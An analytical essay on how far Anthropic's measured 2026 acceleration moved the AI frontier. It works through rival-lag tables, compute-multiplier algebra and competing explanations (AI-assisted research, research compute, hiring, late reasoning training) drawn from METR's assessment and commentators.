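The 10.8 months are Anthropic's lead over a hypothetical Anthropic that never sped up. The frontier is not necessarily 10.8 months ahead of where it would have been without the company. If Anthropic began the year behind another lab, the first part of its extra progress only closed the gap.

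Suppose we measure everything in months of Anthropic's earlier progress. Its lead over the best rival after a year is then 22.8 months, minus the rival's progress over the same year, minus the gap at the start. These are the leads for some invented gaps and rival speeds:

| Gap at the start | Rival at Anthropic's old pace | Rival at 1.4 times that pace | Rival at 1.9 times that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
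| None | +10.8 | +6.0 | 0 |
| 3 months | +7.8 | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| 6 months | +4.8 | 0 | −6.0 |

With the same measured acceleration, Anthropic could end the year almost eleven months ahead of its best rival or six months behind. Even a lead doesn't measure how far the company moved the frontier, since some of the lead may come from compute, and rivals might soon have found the same methods.

METR's 1.4, which converts to 4.8 months, is closer to what we want to know because the comparison includes other developers' models. The drop from 1.9 is also consistent with the assessment's caution that Anthropic's slow earlier growth may have made its acceleration look larger. But we still can't tell from the 1.4 figure whose methods caused the faster progress.

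### A jump or a faster trend

Anthropic could also have reached its present lead through one large jump. Mowshowitz notes that, with only public models, one could argue that Mythos was a step up and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Adding internal models made that harder to argue and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A mixture of a jump and faster growth remains possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the data quite well. Starting the faster trend ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview gave a rate 1.69 times the earlier one. dprkay guesses that progress is now about twice as fast as before, but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026.

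The two accounts can give nearly the same lead today. If Mythos Preview represented eight months of progress in two, it put Anthropic six months ahead of trend in April 2026. If the company then progressed at 1.63 times its old pace until October, its lead is now 6 + 0.63 × 6, or 9.8 months. A steady pace of 1.9 times the old one gives 10.8 months. A year later, the lead would be 17.3 months on the first account and 21.6 on the second. The data to October 2026 are little help in deciding which to expect.

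METR's conclusion about training compute does not fully settle what caused the jump because, as dprkay points out, it may apply only to the change in slope. Training compute could have grown at its usual average rate while Anthropic used unusually little on one model and unusually much on the next. The later Opus models may also have improved faster because Anthropic could train them on the output of its own larger model, Mythos, a technique called distillation.

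### How much faster methods must have improved

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling overall progress requires methods to improve more than twice as fast as before. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its redacted evidence.

Effective compute grows at the rate ln G + ln R. If overall progress doubles while compute growth stays the same, the new rate of algorithmic progress, R′, has to satisfy

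ln G + ln R′ = 2 × (ln G + ln R)

Subtracting ln G from both sides and dividing by ln R gives

ln R′ / ln R = 2 + ln G / ln R

With G at 4.1 and R at 10x a year, multipliers have to grow 2.6 times as fast as before. With R at 3x, they have to grow 3.3 times as fast. The increase is larger because methods started with a smaller share of total progress and have to make up for compute growth not speeding up. Cotra's range is roughly 2.5 to 3 times, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

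"Times as fast" refers here to the logarithm of the yearly multiplier. The multiplier would rise from 3x to 37x, or from 10x to 410x. The 410x figure is above the top of the published ranges for R, which is 300x. Either Anthropic's methods have improved at a rate nobody has measured before, or the old R was well below 10x, or the index overstates the acceleration.

Cotra then estimates how much more productive researchers must have become. New methods come from researchers' work and from compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two are equally important, the rate of discovery is proportional to

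labour^0.5 × research compute^0.5

If research compute grows no faster than before, making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times, because a lab that makes discoveries faster also runs out of easy ones faster. Ten times as much labour here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because they would get in each other's way.

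Anthropic staff gave estimates as high as 12 times in informal polls on the company's internal chat. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to 10, but METR gave the polls little weight because the respondents had not thought about their answers for long. Code output is a weaker but less subjective check. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' total output, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling.

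### If AI assistance caused the speed-up

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and believes other factors contributed more in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which equals 2^0.8 after rounding.

Applying the 80% to the whole 10.8 months would attribute 8.6 months to AI and 2.2 to everything else. That probably overstates AI's contribution, since its share was smaller at the start of the year.

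The public evidence for the 80% is much weaker than the public evidence for the acceleration. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, and METR said it had no decisive evidence. Anthropic's employees also disagreed. One researcher quoted in the assessment favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted mentioned hiring, and both ranked it among their top two factors.

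If METR is right, most of the extra methods still count towards Anthropic's multiplier. A method that halves the compute needed is worth 2x whether a person or Claude thought of it. METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on their own, so Anthropic's researchers were presumably still choosing what to pursue.

But the effect on the frontier could be much smaller, because rivals have similar tools. dprkay reads a graph from OpenAI as showing that the top tenth of its researchers used at least $7,500 worth of AI output a day by mid-August 2026, about double the figure five weeks earlier. If AI agents make discoveries easier at every leading lab, they also shorten the rival lag. Anthropic would then find more methods, but each would bring capabilities forward by less. To keep the full benefit for long, Anthropic would need better agents than its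 rivals, such as an unreleased model better than anything OpenAI has.

Hiring raises a similar difficulty. An experienced researcher who joins Anthropic from another lab speeds up Anthropic and slows down the other lab, so part of Anthropic's gain may not be a gain for the industry as a whole.

### If reasoning training arrived late

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to the assessment with an explanation that gives Anthropic's ideas much less credit. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. nostalgebraist argues that this was a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models dominated the frontier for a while. Anthropic's models showed no similar speed-up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

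On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, probably because of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which helped OpenAI first and Anthropic about a year later. If AI-assisted research had caused a second, separate doubling, we might expect the frontier to be advancing four times as fast as before 2024, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of that. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

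METR's estimate is lower when it includes other labs' models, which gives this explanation some support. Those labs' progress had already sped up before October 2025, so including their models should make Anthropic's later change look smaller, as it did. But if Anthropic had only caught up with OpenAI's pace, we would expect an estimate near 1 rather than 1.4. nostalgebraist answers that Anthropic was already improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, and so is slightly faster again now.

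The timing is harder to explain. If Anthropic rebuilt o1's method within weeks, as rumoured, it then took another year to get the main benefit. The hard part could have been running reinforcement learning at large scale, but METR's evidence on Anthropic's reinforcement learning is not public.

dprkay puts the recent trend in Anthropic's index at 29 points a year. Dividing by the 1.9-fold speed-up gives about 15 points a year before October 2025, close to the 14 that Epoch AI measured for the whole frontier after o1. If a point meant the same on both indices, Anthropic would have been keeping pace with the reasoning-era frontier before its own speed-up, contrary to nostalgebraist's account. But Anthropic calculates its index itself, so the scales may differ.

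If nostalgebraist is right about the whole acceleration, the 10.8 months come mostly from an idea that OpenAI used first. Anthropic would deserve credit for making it work in Claude and for any improvements of its own, but the basic method would have zero effect in the rival-lag model because a rival already had it.

### If research compute did much of the work

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts METR's 80% as a starting point but argues that it combines the effects of AI agents and of more compute for experiments. Agents let researchers think of and program more experiments, which need chips to run on, so a company whose researchers became much more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more compute too. This could happen even if training compute did not grow faster, because a lab can expand its experiments while its largest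 training runs grow at the usual rate.

Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplies researchers' output by K and the company also multiplies its research compute by K, progress is multiplied by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. Measured in logarithms, labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. Of the 10.8 months, that would be 4.8 months for AI, 3.9 for research compute and 2.2 for other causes.

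The model also lowers the productivity gain that Cotra's decomposition requires. If research compute stays on its old trend, labour has to increase by 2.6^(1/0.55), or 5.7 times, for multipliers to grow 2.6 times as fast. If research compute increases in proportion to labour, an increase of 2.6 times is enough. The lower figure is much easier to reconcile with Kwa's estimate of more than 2 times, and would mean that the staff who reported 12 times were overestimating their gains or describing only part of their work.

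Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. The company's resources were growing, and Todd put its revenue growth at about 10x a year in spring 2026, against 3x to 4x for OpenAI. But chips are scarce, and Anthropic also needs them to serve customers and train models. If each additional chip for experiments costs more than the last, the company would expand research compute by less than K, and AI would account for more of the acceleration.

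One could also reasonably credit AI with the whole 80%. If Anthropic bought the extra research compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra compute nor the productivity gain. But if the company had been unable to get the chips, AI would have produced a much smaller acceleration. As with two methods that work better together, the share credited to each depends on which one we imagine removing.

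More research compute let Anthropic find more methods of its own by testing more candidates, at considerable expense. These methods are real and count towards its multiplier, but rivals with similar budgets could probably find many of them the same way. Some of the chips Anthropic used would also otherwise have run other labs' experiments. The 3.9 months are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic has better ideas than its competitors.

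### The missing estimate for the frontier

Nobody seems to have published an estimate, based on compute multipliers, of how many months Anthropic moved the frontier. The closest figure, in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, comes from the trend of a capability index and covers only one model. It also doesn't separate the effect of better methods from that of extra compute, and its author could not find reliable compute estimates for recent models. The regression by Mertens and colleagues includes a developer effect for Anthropic, but that estimate only covers the period up to March 2025, before any of this acceleration, and its range is too wide to help.

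METR saw much of the data needed for such an estimate. With Anthropic's measurements of pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, an analyst could try to compare the models of October 2026 with a scaling curve for the methods of October 2025. That comparison would give the company's multiplier for the year without requiring a guess at R. Anthropic could publish the multiplier and the scale at which it applies without describing any of its methods, although rivals might infer from the multiplier how much was left to find.

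To estimate the effect on the frontier from the multiplier, the analyst would also need to know which of the methods OpenAI and Google already had in October 2025, and which they found during the following year. The analyst can't reliably determine that from Anthropic's own records, so METR would need similar access to at least one of Anthropic's rivals.
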